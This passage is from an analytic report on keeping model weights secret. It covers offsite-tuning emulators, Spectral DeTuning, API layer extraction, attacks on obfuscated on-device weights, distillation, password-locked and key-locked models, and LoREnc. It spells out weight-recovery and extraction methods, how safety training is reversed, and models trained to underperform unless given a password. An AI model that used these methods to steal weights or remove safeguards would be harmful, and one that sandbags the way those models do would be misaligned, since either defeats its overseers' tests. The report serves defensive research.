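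### A closer copy trains better and gives away more

The owner wants the emulator to resemble the real middle closely enough to guide training, but not closely enough to replace it. Distillation shows how these aims conflict. The scores below are perplexities on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and emulator | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Gap |
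|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, layers dropped | 30.48 | 19.69 | 10.79 |
| GPT-2 XL, layers dropped and distilled | 17.64 | 14.94 | 2.70 |
| OPT-1.3B, layers dropped | 18.44 | 14.63 | 3.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, layers dropped and distilled | 15.54 | 13.15 | 2.39 |

Distillation improved the plug-in in both cases, but it improved the emulator more. The tuned emulator scored much worse than the full, untuned GPT-2 XL (20.44) before distillation, but better than it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning and quantisation, but these left too small a gap between the emulator and the plug-in.

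Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, looked for changes that would weaken the emulator more than the plug-in. Their method uses reinforcement learning to estimate which layers matter most and replaces some of the less important ones with small trained networks. It then lowers the rank of the attention matrices in the emulator's remaining original layers.

On OPT-1.3B, the rank reduction lowered the untuned emulator's average over the eight tests from 41.2 to 32.6 percent. Fine-tuning on each task removed most of this difference, and the emulator then averaged 46.2 percent with the reduction and 47.1 percent without it. An owner who judged the emulator by its untuned scores would therefore think it much safer than it is.

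The same step could also worsen results for honest users. On GPT-2 XL, the plug-in went from a tie on WebQuestions, at 24.4 percent each, to a 4.9-point lead, but its own score fell to 21.2 percent. On LLaMA-7B, its score fell from 43.2 to 33.7 percent.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, a later paper from largely the same group, express the trade-off as a quantity for the owner to minimise:

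(L_plug − L_full) − λ(L_emu − L_plug)

where

- L_plug, L_full and L_emu are the losses (errors on the task) of the plug-in, the fully fine-tuned model and the tuned emulator;
- λ (lambda) sets how much the owner cares about protecting the model compared with the quality of the plug-in.

The first bracket is the quality that the user loses by not having the full model, and the second is the security gap. (The formula printed in the paper has the second bracket the other way round, which would reward a strong emulator.)

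An owner cannot calculate this before the user has trained anything, so GradOT uses a substitute. It tries to keep the emulator's gradients, the adjustments computed during training, close to the real model's while making the emulator's answers as bad as possible. It uses a score that weighs these two effects to choose which parts of the attention and feed-forward matrices to remove. For OPT-1.3B, this takes about 10 minutes, compared with 60 hours for the original distillation.

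The next table shows GradOT's results on WebQuestions, in percent.

| Model | Full model, untuned | Tuned emulator | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.6 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.8 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0 | 29.6 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.0 | 37.9 | 48.1 |

Averaged over all eight tests, GradOT's plug-in for OPT-1.3B beat the tuned emulator by 4.8 points, twice the gap with the original method. But an average can hide a large gain in the one skill that matters. On WebQuestions, the emulator got 89 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, more than it did with the original method.

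The gap was 9 to 10 points on the larger models, which is better for owners. But the tuned emulators of these models still answered far more questions than the untuned originals.

Owners could also share much less of the model. Zhang and colleagues cut OPT-6.7B down to an emulator with only 6 of its 32 layers, including the trainable ones, and found that the layers trained in it still improved the full model. They needed to keep 50 to 60 percent of the layers to get close to the performance of full fine-tuning.

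### What the emulator reveals about the withheld weights

These gaps measure how useful an emulator is, but a user may also learn about the withheld weights from it. If the owner only drops layers, the remaining layers are exact copies. In the OPT-6.7B experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the user would receive 22 of the 32 layers unaltered. Distillation changes the middle layers but leaves the outer layers as exact copies.

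Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled out leaks and called for research on whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator. Zhang and colleagues thought the most effective way to attempt this was to repeat layers. They argued that reconstruction is hard because their tuned emulators did not reach the full model's untuned performance. For OPT-6.7B, the tuned emulator did score below the untuned full model on HellaSwag (43.4 against 50.5 percent), but it scored above it on WebQuestions (22.1 against 8.8 percent). Their argument also omits what a user could learn from the plug-in model's answers, which the owner has to provide for the arrangement to be useful.

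Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) write in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* that the emulator leaks information about the base. They used the number of shared layers as a rough measure of the risk and left proper measurement for later work.

The researchers tested attacks only on the user's data, during fine-tuning by split deployment, with the whole middle of the model on the owner's server. The user gets no emulator in this setup, but the server can reconstruct the private text from the intermediate results it receives. For OPT-6.7B trained on WebQuestions, the reconstructions scored 89 out of 100 for overlap with the original text. Defences that distorted the intermediate results reduced this to about 40. With an emulator, the training data never leaves the user, so a server cannot attack it in this way, but the owner has to reveal more of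 the model.

Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, avoid emulators altogether. The owner and the user both send their material to a cloud company's machine with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read. About 5 percent of GPT-2 XL's parameters stay inside it. The rest leave in scrambled form, multiplied by the inverse of a random matrix R. The data X is multiplied by R, which cancels out:

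(XᵀR)(R⁻¹W) = XᵀW

The operator sees the two scrambled matrices, and the calculation still gives the right result. On WebQuestions, GPT-2 XL scored 32.6 percent with this protection and 32.4 percent without it, compared with 19.9 percent for offsite-tuning. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because ordinary fine-tuning reached only 26.4 percent in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. Nearly half of the difference probably comes from how the two groups trained their models.

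Frikha and colleagues simulated the sealed area with a second GPU. They argued that the scrambling is secure because infinitely many combinations of data and weights would fit what the operator sees, but they did not test this with attacks. The scrambling does leak some information. It uses orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect the data, to keep rounding errors small. For such matrices, (R⁻¹W)ᵀ(R⁻¹W) = WᵀW, so the operator can calculate the exact singular values of W, which measure how strongly it scales data along its main directions. It is unclear how much this would help a thief.

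### Emulators and misuse

The security condition was designed to protect the owner's business and is a poor test for misuse. An attacker does not need to return the outer layers. An emulator of a very capable model could be clearly worse than the original but still better than anything else the attacker can download.

An owner worried about misuse should therefore fine-tune the emulator on the hazardous task and compare it with the best public models given the same training. The studies above used ordinary question-answering, text-prediction and image tests, so they are little help in predicting the result of this comparison. A user could probably remove the emulator's refusals as easily as those of an open model.

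Offsite-tuning also removes a safeguard of hosted fine-tuning, because the model owner never sees the training data and so can't inspect it for harmful material. The owner can test the plug-in model before deployment and refuse to run it, but the user still has the tuned emulator.

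## Recovering weights that were withheld

Withholding part of a model protects it only while outsiders cannot replace that part. If the developer publishes related weights or lets people use the model, an attacker may be able to calculate the missing weights or train a substitute without stealing any files.

Exact recovery produces the withheld weights themselves, or a set that gives the same outputs for every input. Functional imitation produces a model that does the attacker's task about as well as the withheld model, whatever its weights are. Imitation is enough for someone who wants help with a dangerous procedure, but someone who wants to run an adapter made for the withheld base is better off with exact recovery.

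### Several merged models reveal their common base

Subtracting an adapter from a merged model recovers the base. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) demonstrates Spectral DeTuning, a method that lets an attacker recover the base without the adapter if the developer has published several merged models with the same base.

Suppose a developer hides a base and publishes three models, each of which differs from it in one entry.

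| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden base | 3 | 5 | 2 |

An attacker with all three models can recover the base by taking a majority vote on each entry. With only A and B, the attacker can see that the two models differ on entries 1 and 2 but cannot tell which model changed which entry.

Real LoRA updates change nearly every entry of a matrix at once, so voting does not work. But each update has a low rank, and this restriction is enough to separate it from the base. For each layer, Spectral DeTuning looks for the matrices that minimise

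‖W′₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + … + ‖W′ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖²

where

- W′ᵢ is the layer's matrix in published model i;
- W is the estimate of the hidden base matrix, which all n models share;
- Mᵢ is the estimate of the update in model i, with a rank of at most r.

Finding W and all the updates together is hard, but finding either is easy if the other is known. The method therefore alternates:

1. Take the average of the published matrices as the first estimate of W.
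2. Subtract W from each published matrix, and keep only the r strongest directions of the difference. This gives a new estimate of each update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its published matrix, and average the results to get a new estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

With five models, the first average equals the base weights plus a fifth of each model's update. Subtracting it from model 1 leaves four fifths of update 1 minus a fifth of each of the other four. The strongest directions in the difference therefore come mostly from update 1, and each round leaves less of the other updates mixed in.

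The attacker does not need to know the rank of each update beforehand. Subtracting one published model from another cancels the base and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues compared all pairs this way and worked out every rank correctly in their tests.

In exact arithmetic, three fine-tuned models are enough to recover the base if their updates have unrelated directions. Real updates overlap and computers round their weights, so an attacker may need more. For an image classifier, Horwitz and colleagues used five models and recovered a base whose internal activations almost perfectly matched the original's. They also reversed the safety training of a version of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 from adapters that other people had made. The method needs no training data and never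 runs the model. It takes under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

Their measure of precision makes the results look more uniform than they are. It averages the logarithms of the layers' errors, because a few badly recovered layers would dominate an ordinary average. If 99 layers had an error of 10⁻¹² and one had an error of 10⁻⁴, the ordinary average would be about 10⁻⁶ and the logarithmic average about 10⁻¹². The measure still had a correlation of 0.88 with how closely the recovered image model's pictures resembled the original's.

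Publishing adapters alone does not expose the base in this way. An ordinary adapter contains only B and A, not the merged matrix W + BA. Any base matrix W of the right size is consistent with B and A, so the attacker has no equation to solve for W, however many adapters are published. The exception is an adapter into which the developer has moved part of the base, as Apple did before compressing its server model.

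How much an attacker gains from recovering the base depends on why the developer withheld it. A developer who publishes a merged model has already released a complete working model. If the hidden base differs only in lacking safety training, recovering it adds little, since refusals are easy to remove anyway. Recovery adds more if the developer used the LoRA update to suppress dangerous knowledge, or if other adapters for the same base are in circulation, since the attacker can then run those adapters on an exact copy.

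A developer can avoid this attack by publishing only one merged model for each hidden base. Full fine-tuning should also make the attack much harder, because Biderman and colleagues found that its weight changes have a far higher rank than LoRA's. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the base's strongest directions before release. This defence is supported by tests, not by a cryptographic proof.

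### Extracting a layer through an API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an attacker could recover part of a hosted model's weights even if the developer had published none. They did this to OpenAI models by examining the scores that the API returned with its answers.

A language model ends its calculation for each token with a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It multiplies them by a final matrix, called the projection layer, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while typical widths are a few thousand. The list of scores is therefore much longer than h, but it can vary in only h independent ways.

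A model with a width of one and a vocabulary of three words could have the column (2, −1, 3) as its final matrix. An internal number of 1 then gives scores of (2, −1, 3) for the three words, and an internal number of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). Every list of scores is a multiple of the same column, so an observer can infer that the width is one. The observer also learns the column's proportions but not its scale, because doubling the matrix and halving the internal number would give the same scores.

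For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts the independent directions in the results. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's width. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

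The same data gives the final matrix multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the small example. With that unknown matrix accounted for, the recovered matrices of the six models had errors about 30 to 670 times smaller than random matrices would have.

Commercial APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could recover scores for the whole vocabulary. They extracted the final matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its full final matrix would cost under $2,000.

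All the earlier layers stayed hidden, and the final layer alone cannot generate text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the final matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, about 2 percent of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4 percent. The matrix's width is useful for estimating a model's size, but an adapter file already reveals the width.

Researchers had previously extracted whole networks by querying them, but those networks were far smaller and simpler than language models. They made tiny changes to the input and measured the output precisely. A language model accepts only whole tokens, and its attention layers and other components do not fit the equations that the older attacks solved.

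Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI approved the extraction from its models and helped confirm the results, after which the researchers deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. They could do this because they still controlled the models, whereas a developer cannot restrict what people measure on weights once those people have downloaded them.

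### Hiding only some of the layers

Split deployment, which runs some layers on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, exposes much more to an attacker than an ordinary API does.

Suppose the developer hides only the final matrix. The attacker runs the public layers and knows exactly which numbers enter the hidden one. If the server returns all the scores, the attacker can collect h independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the matching outputs as the columns of Y. Since WX = Y, the hidden matrix is

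W = YX⁻¹

For a width of 4,096, this takes 4,096 suitable inputs. Unlike in the API attack, the attacker can see X, so there is no unknown multiplier. Carlini and colleagues describe work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), who extracted a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public.

No formula recovers the weights of a block of several layers with attention and other non-linear steps, so the attacker has to train a replacement to imitate the block. A hidden block in the middle of the model returns 4,096 numbers for each token, or 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits per number. An API that returns only a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives at most 17 bits. Many of the extra bits will be redundant, but they still make the block easier to imitate than a model behind such an API.

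Offsite-tuning gives some idea of how well a replacement might work, because the tuned emulator for OPT-1.3B scored only slightly below the plug-in model on average. A user of split deployment could collect the same kind of training data that Xiao and colleagues used to distil the emulator. However, Xiao and colleagues started from some of the original middle layers, which an attacker would not have.

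Casper and colleagues think attackers have the advantage when the hidden part is small, at least for the small models that researchers have mostly studied. For large language models, they say researchers do not understand well how the effort needed for reconstruction depends on the size of the model or the share of it that is hidden. Early studies of language models also did not measure the effect of where the developer splits the model, and they tried only a few kinds of attack.

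Some evidence suggests that hiding a very small share of a model's weights protects it poorly, even if the model is useless without them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes NNSplitter as a scheme that alters about 0.002 percent of a model's weights and keeps the true values in secure hardware. Ahn and colleagues tested NNSplitter on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The altered model scored 0.187 for how well its pictures matched their prompts, compared with 0.267 for the original. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought the score back to 0.267. Ahn and colleagues were comparing NNSplitter with their own scheme, but the result is plausible because almost all of the original weights were still in the file.

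The choice of which layers to withhold probably matters because it determines what the server sends back. If the developer withholds the last layers and returns only finished tokens, each request reveals little. Withholding a middle block reveals more, because the server must return the block's full output for the user's layers to continue. The effect of model size is harder to guess. A larger block gives attackers more to imitate, but they can start from the most similar open model, and open models keep improving.

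A developer considering split deployment could measure the risk by training a replacement for the hidden layers on the data that users would see. The replacement should start from the best public model, and the developer should test it on the capability that the hidden layers are supposed to protect.

### Hidden weights on the user's machine

Some designers avoid the delays of split deployment by putting the whole model on the user's machine and protecting the secret part there. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would in principle protect that part, but Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

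Most designers instead use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area like the one ObfuscaTune used on a cloud company's machine. On phones and laptops, this area often has only 16 to 128 megabytes of memory, and a single matrix in Meta's Llama 3 8B takes up 112 megabytes. Designers therefore scramble the weights and leave them on the ordinary graphics processor, which does the large multiplications. The sealed area keeps the key and does only small calculations. In theory, someone who copies the scrambled weights gets nothing useful.

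Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examined one such scheme, TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the rows and columns of the weight matrices. To keep the shuffles secret while the model runs, the sealed area adds a random mask m to the data a before sending it out. The graphics processor then calculates

(a + m)W = aW + mW

and the sealed area subtracts mW to get the right answer. If every mask is new and random, the owner of the machine learns nothing from the masked data. But the sealed area has to calculate mW for each new mask, which is as much work as the multiplication it was trying to avoid. In tests with Llama 3 8B, a user would have waited 187 seconds for the first token.

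One shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance, store the product of each with W, and mix them in new random proportions each time. With ten stored masks, the wait fell to 3.6 seconds. But every mixture stays within the same ten directions, so an attacker who learns those directions can ignore them and look at everything else in the data. For example, if the only stored mask is (1, 1, 0) and the data is (4, 1, 7), the masked data may be (9, 6, 7) or (104, 101, 7), but the third number is always 7 and the first is always 3 more than the second.

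Saini and colleagues used this to work out the secret shuffles, one layer at a time.

| Model | Size of the shuffle | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 positions | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 positions | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 positions | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 positions | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, recovering the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model would take a little over three hours. Doubling the size of the shuffle roughly quadruples the time, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the matrix. A larger model is therefore only modestly harder to recover under this kind of scheme. The reconstructed 8-billion-parameter model was an exact copy and scored the same 82.34 percent on grade-school mathematics as the original. It also produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected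 version, because it no longer needed the sealed area.

Storing more masks did not prevent the attack but made it take proportionally longer. Memory also limits the number of masks, and a sealed area with 128 megabytes can hold about 56 for Llama 3 8B.

The attacker must fully control the machine, know the scheme's design and be able to send chosen inputs to the sealed area. Saini and colleagues carried out the attack on a simulation, not a commercial product. They also attacked a version of TransLinkGuard with stored masks, arguing that a practical version would need them. A version that used new masks each time would resist this attack but would be too slow for most users.

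Zhou and colleagues attacked a wider group of schemes without sending chosen inputs to the sealed area. They found that the way seven published schemes scramble weights is always a special case of

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where

- W̃ is the scrambled matrix that the attacker sees;
- S changes a small number of entries;
- L is a low-rank mask, which can change every entry but only along a few directions;
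- D multiplies each column by its own secret number;
- Π shuffles the columns.

None of these operations hides the directions of the columns well. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by ten gives (30, 40), which is longer but points the same way. Moving a column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction either. If the owner made the secret model by fine-tuning a public one, its columns still resemble the public model's. An attacker can then match the two sets of columns by direction to undo the shuffle, and estimate the original lengths.

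An attacker needs another step to remove the low-rank mask. Several of the schemes regularly replace their secret keys to stop an attacker from gathering evidence about any one key, but each replacement gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights, with a different low-rank mask. Comparing these versions reveals the masks, much as comparing several merged models reveals their common base, so replacing the keys more often can make the weights easier to recover.

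Finally, the attacker queries the protected model to collect examples, at most 1 percent of the original training data, and fine-tunes the reconstructed model on them. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four language and image models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on classification tasks when the scheme combined all four kinds of scrambling.

| What the attacker uses | Average accuracy |
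|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, without the attack | 39.7% |
| Public base model, fine-tuned on the small set | 62.5% |
| Reconstructed model | 90.0% |
| Original weights, fully exposed | 91.1% |

The attack closed 96 percent of the gap between the public base and the secret model. It imitated the secret model without recovering every weight exactly, and the reconstructed model was almost as good at the task. An owner who checked only whether the weights matched would have missed most of the damage.

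The two attacks exploited different mistakes. Saini and colleagues took advantage of masks that were not truly random, and they needed no public model related to the secret one. Zhou and colleagues relied on such a model, so their attack would presumably fail if the owner had trained the secret model from scratch and released nothing similar. Both groups assumed that the sealed area itself was secure. Attacks on the hardware, such as measuring its timing or power use, are a further risk.

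Zhou and colleagues also propose a new scheme that mixes rows and columns, so that the original directions are lost. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2 percent, about the same as starting from the public base. But they tested it only against their existing attack, designed for the older schemes, and do not claim it would withstand an attack designed for it. The designers of the older schemes had also shown that a few obvious attacks failed.

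Newer processors, including some of Nvidia's data-centre chips, can seal off enough memory to run an entire large model. That would remove the need to leave scrambled weights outside the sealed memory. But many of the ordinary devices these schemes were meant for still lack such hardware.

### Imitating a model through its answers

An attacker who can only exchange text with a hosted model can still train another model on its answers. OpenAI and Google made it harder to extract a layer by restricting the scores that their APIs returned, but they did not prevent this kind of distillation. The attacker trains on the same useful answers that a provider has to give its customers.

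In a very small attempt to imitate the secret models, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the public base models in the last table on roughly 600 to 3,900 examples per task. The imitations scored 62.5 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for the secret models. An attacker could probably do better. One imitation scored 51 percent, about the same as guessing, on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, and better training or more queries would surely improve on that.

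Imitation can fully reproduce a narrow skill. In the *Heirloom* experiments, a newer model that learned from an old personal model's film tags slightly outscored the old one. Copying everything a large model knows would take far more data. By the storage estimates that Thinking Machines used for adapters, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold as much as 16 billion tokens can teach. This is only a rough guide, and an attacker would probably need less data, since they would normally start from an open model that already has much of the same knowledge and ask only about the subjects that matter to them.

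Safeguards on the hosted model limit what an imitation can learn about dangerous subjects, because a refusal contains no hazardous knowledge to copy. But an attacker can still train the imitation on answers to harmless requests, which can teach it general skills such as planning a long task or finding errors in code. These skills could matter for misuse, since general failings such as poor time management held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests. An attacker might correct such weaknesses by training a model to imitate a stronger one on ordinary programming tasks.

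An imitation is also an approximate base model, but it may not work with the original's adapters, because learning the same answers does not give it the same internal representations. The reconstructed models of Zhou and colleagues would be more likely to work, since they contain most of the original weights nearly unchanged.

A provider can slow distillation by limiting how many requests each customer sends and watching for accounts that collect answers systematically. These measures hinder attackers who need many answers, so they protect a broad range of abilities better than a single narrow skill that an attacker can copy with a few thousand ordinary-looking questions.

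## Weights that need a key or a missing module

In some designs, the developer publishes a file that anyone can run without a server or sealed hardware, but withholds a small part that reveals a hidden skill or repairs deliberate damage. The missing part may be a password, a list of positions, a few matrices or a block of the network. Withholding it only helps if nobody can guess it or get the same result by training the published weights.

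### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They did this to learn whether people who test models for dangerous abilities could bring out hidden skills, not to protect anything.

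Each training question was paired with a weak model's answer when it appeared alone and with a strong model's answer when the password surrounded it. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the password was in the prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of code.

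Training on 512 examples of one type of problem also unlocked the others. The models usually did as well on those as if they had trained on every type, even when each type had its own password. The strong answers had been in the weights all along, and the models had only learned when to give them, which is about as easy to reverse as a refusal.

Someone who has no good examples but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the locked model's programming skill. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. Building the lock in from the start made it a little harder to remove. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the password from scratch took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

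### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues wanted a lock that a few demonstrations could not open, so they used a key that rearranges the model's weights instead of one that goes in the prompt. The key to one of their Tiered Language Models is a list of swaps. Some exchange attention heads between layers, and others exchange single neurons in the feed-forward layers. The weights keep the same values, but the model uses them in a different order. For example, if one neuron doubles its input and a later one squares it, an input of 3 becomes 36. If the two neurons trade places, it becomes 18.

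An ordinary model cannot cope with such swaps. When the researchers randomly rearranged 5 percent of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. The developer therefore has to choose the key before pretraining and train both arrangements together:

1. In joint pretraining, the model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable parameters, about 5 percent of the total, learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement. The rest learn from both, so the public arrangement comes to rely on them.
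2. In private fine-tuning, the developer freezes the other 95 percent and trains the swappable parameters on private data, in the keyed arrangement.

The second stage minimises

L_private + βD

where

- L_private is the keyed model's error on the private data;
- D measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted since pretraining;
- β (beta) sets how strongly to penalise that drift, and was 0.1 in the experiments.

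Training the keyed arrangement on only every twentieth step adds about 5 percent to the computation. The public model also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

The researchers hid three kinds of ability in models of 180 million and 650 million parameters:

| Model | What the key unlocks | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million | Spanish | Steady improvement | No improvement |
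| 650 million | Following instructions | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| 180 million | 400 invented biographies | All recalled | None recalled |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers. Another 180-million-parameter model had three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each higher level included the languages of the levels below it.

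### What the attacks tested

El Feghali and colleagues tested extraction only on the biographies in the 180-million-parameter model. In the first attack, they fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled none of the others, even after 100 passes through the data. El Feghali and colleagues contrast this result with password-locked models, which a few examples can unlock.

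The comparison is unfair. The researchers generated the biographies at random, so one person's job and salary can't be used to predict anyone else's. Learning half of them could not help with the other half unless the training restored the hidden arrangement, and it did not. But Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills such as programming, where a model can learn a lot from one good answer about how to write the next. A fairer test would put the same 400 biographies behind a password and attack both models the same way.

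An attacker may not need the hidden copy to obtain a real skill. The instruction-following model learned from Alpaca's public training examples, so anyone could fine-tune the public arrangement on them, and it would presumably learn to follow instructions as other base models do. Locking a skill gives more protection when good training data is scarce, as it may be for hazardous subjects. The researchers could test whether the hidden copy leaks by teaching the hidden skill to the public arrangement and to a model that never had it, then checking whether the public arrangement learns faster. They did not run this test for Spanish or instruction-following.

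The second attack applied random parts of the correct key. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90 percent of the swaps were in place, so someone who steals half of the key gains almost nothing directly. But the full key produces a model that also predicts ordinary English well, so an attacker might search for the key by using those predictions to tell better guesses from worse ones. The attacker might also fine-tune a model with only part of the key applied. The recall scores don't show whether either approach would work.

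The third attack looked for traces of the key in the published weights. After private fine-tuning, the swapped neurons tend to have smaller weights than the others. A detector that ranked heads and neurons by the size of their weights found the swapped ones with an F1 score of about 54 percent. The researchers told the detector how many units had been swapped, so this score means that about 54 percent of its picks were right and that it found the same share of the swapped units. An attacker would still have to work out which unit trades places with which, but would have far fewer candidates to consider. In the model with three keys, the best F1 score was 41 percent.

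El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They offer no cryptographic proof, and they say they have not tested searches for the permutation or attacks that combine several kinds of evidence. Their models are also far too small to have dangerous skills, so the experiments used Spanish and biographies instead.

### One key for every copy

With the best possible encoding, the key would take up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter model and about 270 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A key this small is easy to send to authorised users, but any of them could easily leak it, and everyone who has the published file could then unlock it. The developer could not change the lock on copies already downloaded, and a new key would require pretraining a new model.

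A developer could instead publish a base model that was not trained on the private data, and give authorised users a LoRA adapter. In the researchers' own comparison, an adapter with 1 percent of the 180-million-parameter model's parameters learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement. That adapter takes up 3 megabytes, and one for a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 2 gigabytes. This is hundreds or thousands of times larger than a key, but still easy to download.

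Withholding an adapter prevents misuse better than releasing a Tiered Language Model, because the public file then contains nothing of the private skill for an attacker to unlock. A Tiered Language Model puts the private skill on every downloader's computer from the first day, and its protection depends on nobody ever finding the arrangement. El Feghali and colleagues reasonably object that withholding an adapter goes against the spirit of open science, because outside researchers cannot study it, and that serving many adapters at once is complicated.

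### Removing the strongest directions

LoREnc, the scheme of Ahn and colleagues, damages the base model so badly that it is useless without an authorised adapter. For each weight matrix, the developer uses a singular value decomposition to separate the few strongest directions from the rest:

W = W̃ + L

Here L holds the strongest directions, four by default, and W̃ is what remains. The developer publishes W̃ and adds L to every authorised adapter, so that

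W̃ + (L + BA) = W + BA

An authorised user gets exactly the fine-tuned model the developer intended. Because the adapter now contains the most important part of the base, the scheme splits the adapter in two. One part becomes a restoration key, which stays in the device's sealed area, and the other is scrambled and kept in ordinary storage. The method needs no training data and adds less than 1 percent overhead when the model runs.

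Removing four directions ruins many models. Stable Diffusion 1.5's score for how well its pictures match their prompts fell from 0.267 to 0.118, and Llama 3's perplexity rose by 8,793. But Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes until the researchers removed 16 directions.

They then tried to repair Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning the damaged weights without an adapter. The table shows the scores and the slowdown for authorised users, which they measured on one block of the model on a phone.

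| Directions removed | Before the attack | After 10,000 samples | After 100,000 samples | Share of the loss regained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 66% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 41% | 28% |

The share for the default setting is (0.231 − 0.118) / (0.267 − 0.118), or 76 percent. Meaningless pictures score 0.118, so the useful part of the scale starts there, not at zero. Ahn and colleagues describe the repaired model as "far below the original", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The attack was also mild, with a single pass through the data, and the scores were still rising as the number of samples grew.

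The fine-tuning itself may have lowered the score. The same attack fully restored the model protected by NNSplitter with fewer samples, yet that model scored only 0.251 with 100,000 samples. If 0.251 is the highest score this attack can reach, the LoREnc model regained 85 percent of what it had lost. But the score only measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and the repaired model may draw worse pictures in other ways.

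Removing more directions protects the model better but slows the phone. Ahn and colleagues ran this attack only on the image generator, so it is unknown how quickly someone could repair a language model. They also don't analyze stolen keys. A thief with one adapter and its key would have a complete fine-tuned model, and with several such sets could use Spectral DeTuning to recover the original base.

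### Modules that the developer can cut out

A safer approach is to gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of the network and delete that part from the public version. Mixture-of-experts models suit this well because their feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design, uses experts that different groups train independently, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each one. It is meant to give data owners control over how others use their data, but a developer could withhold an expert for safety in the same way.

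Knowledge does not normally stay in one part of a model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) confined it by controlling which parameters each text could change. The researchers added extra neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, let the unwanted stories update only designated neurons, and then deleted the extra neurons. A little further training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. The method did best when only some of the unwanted stories were labelled. With complete labels, a conventional unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted text, at first produced larger errors on those stories than gradient routing did.

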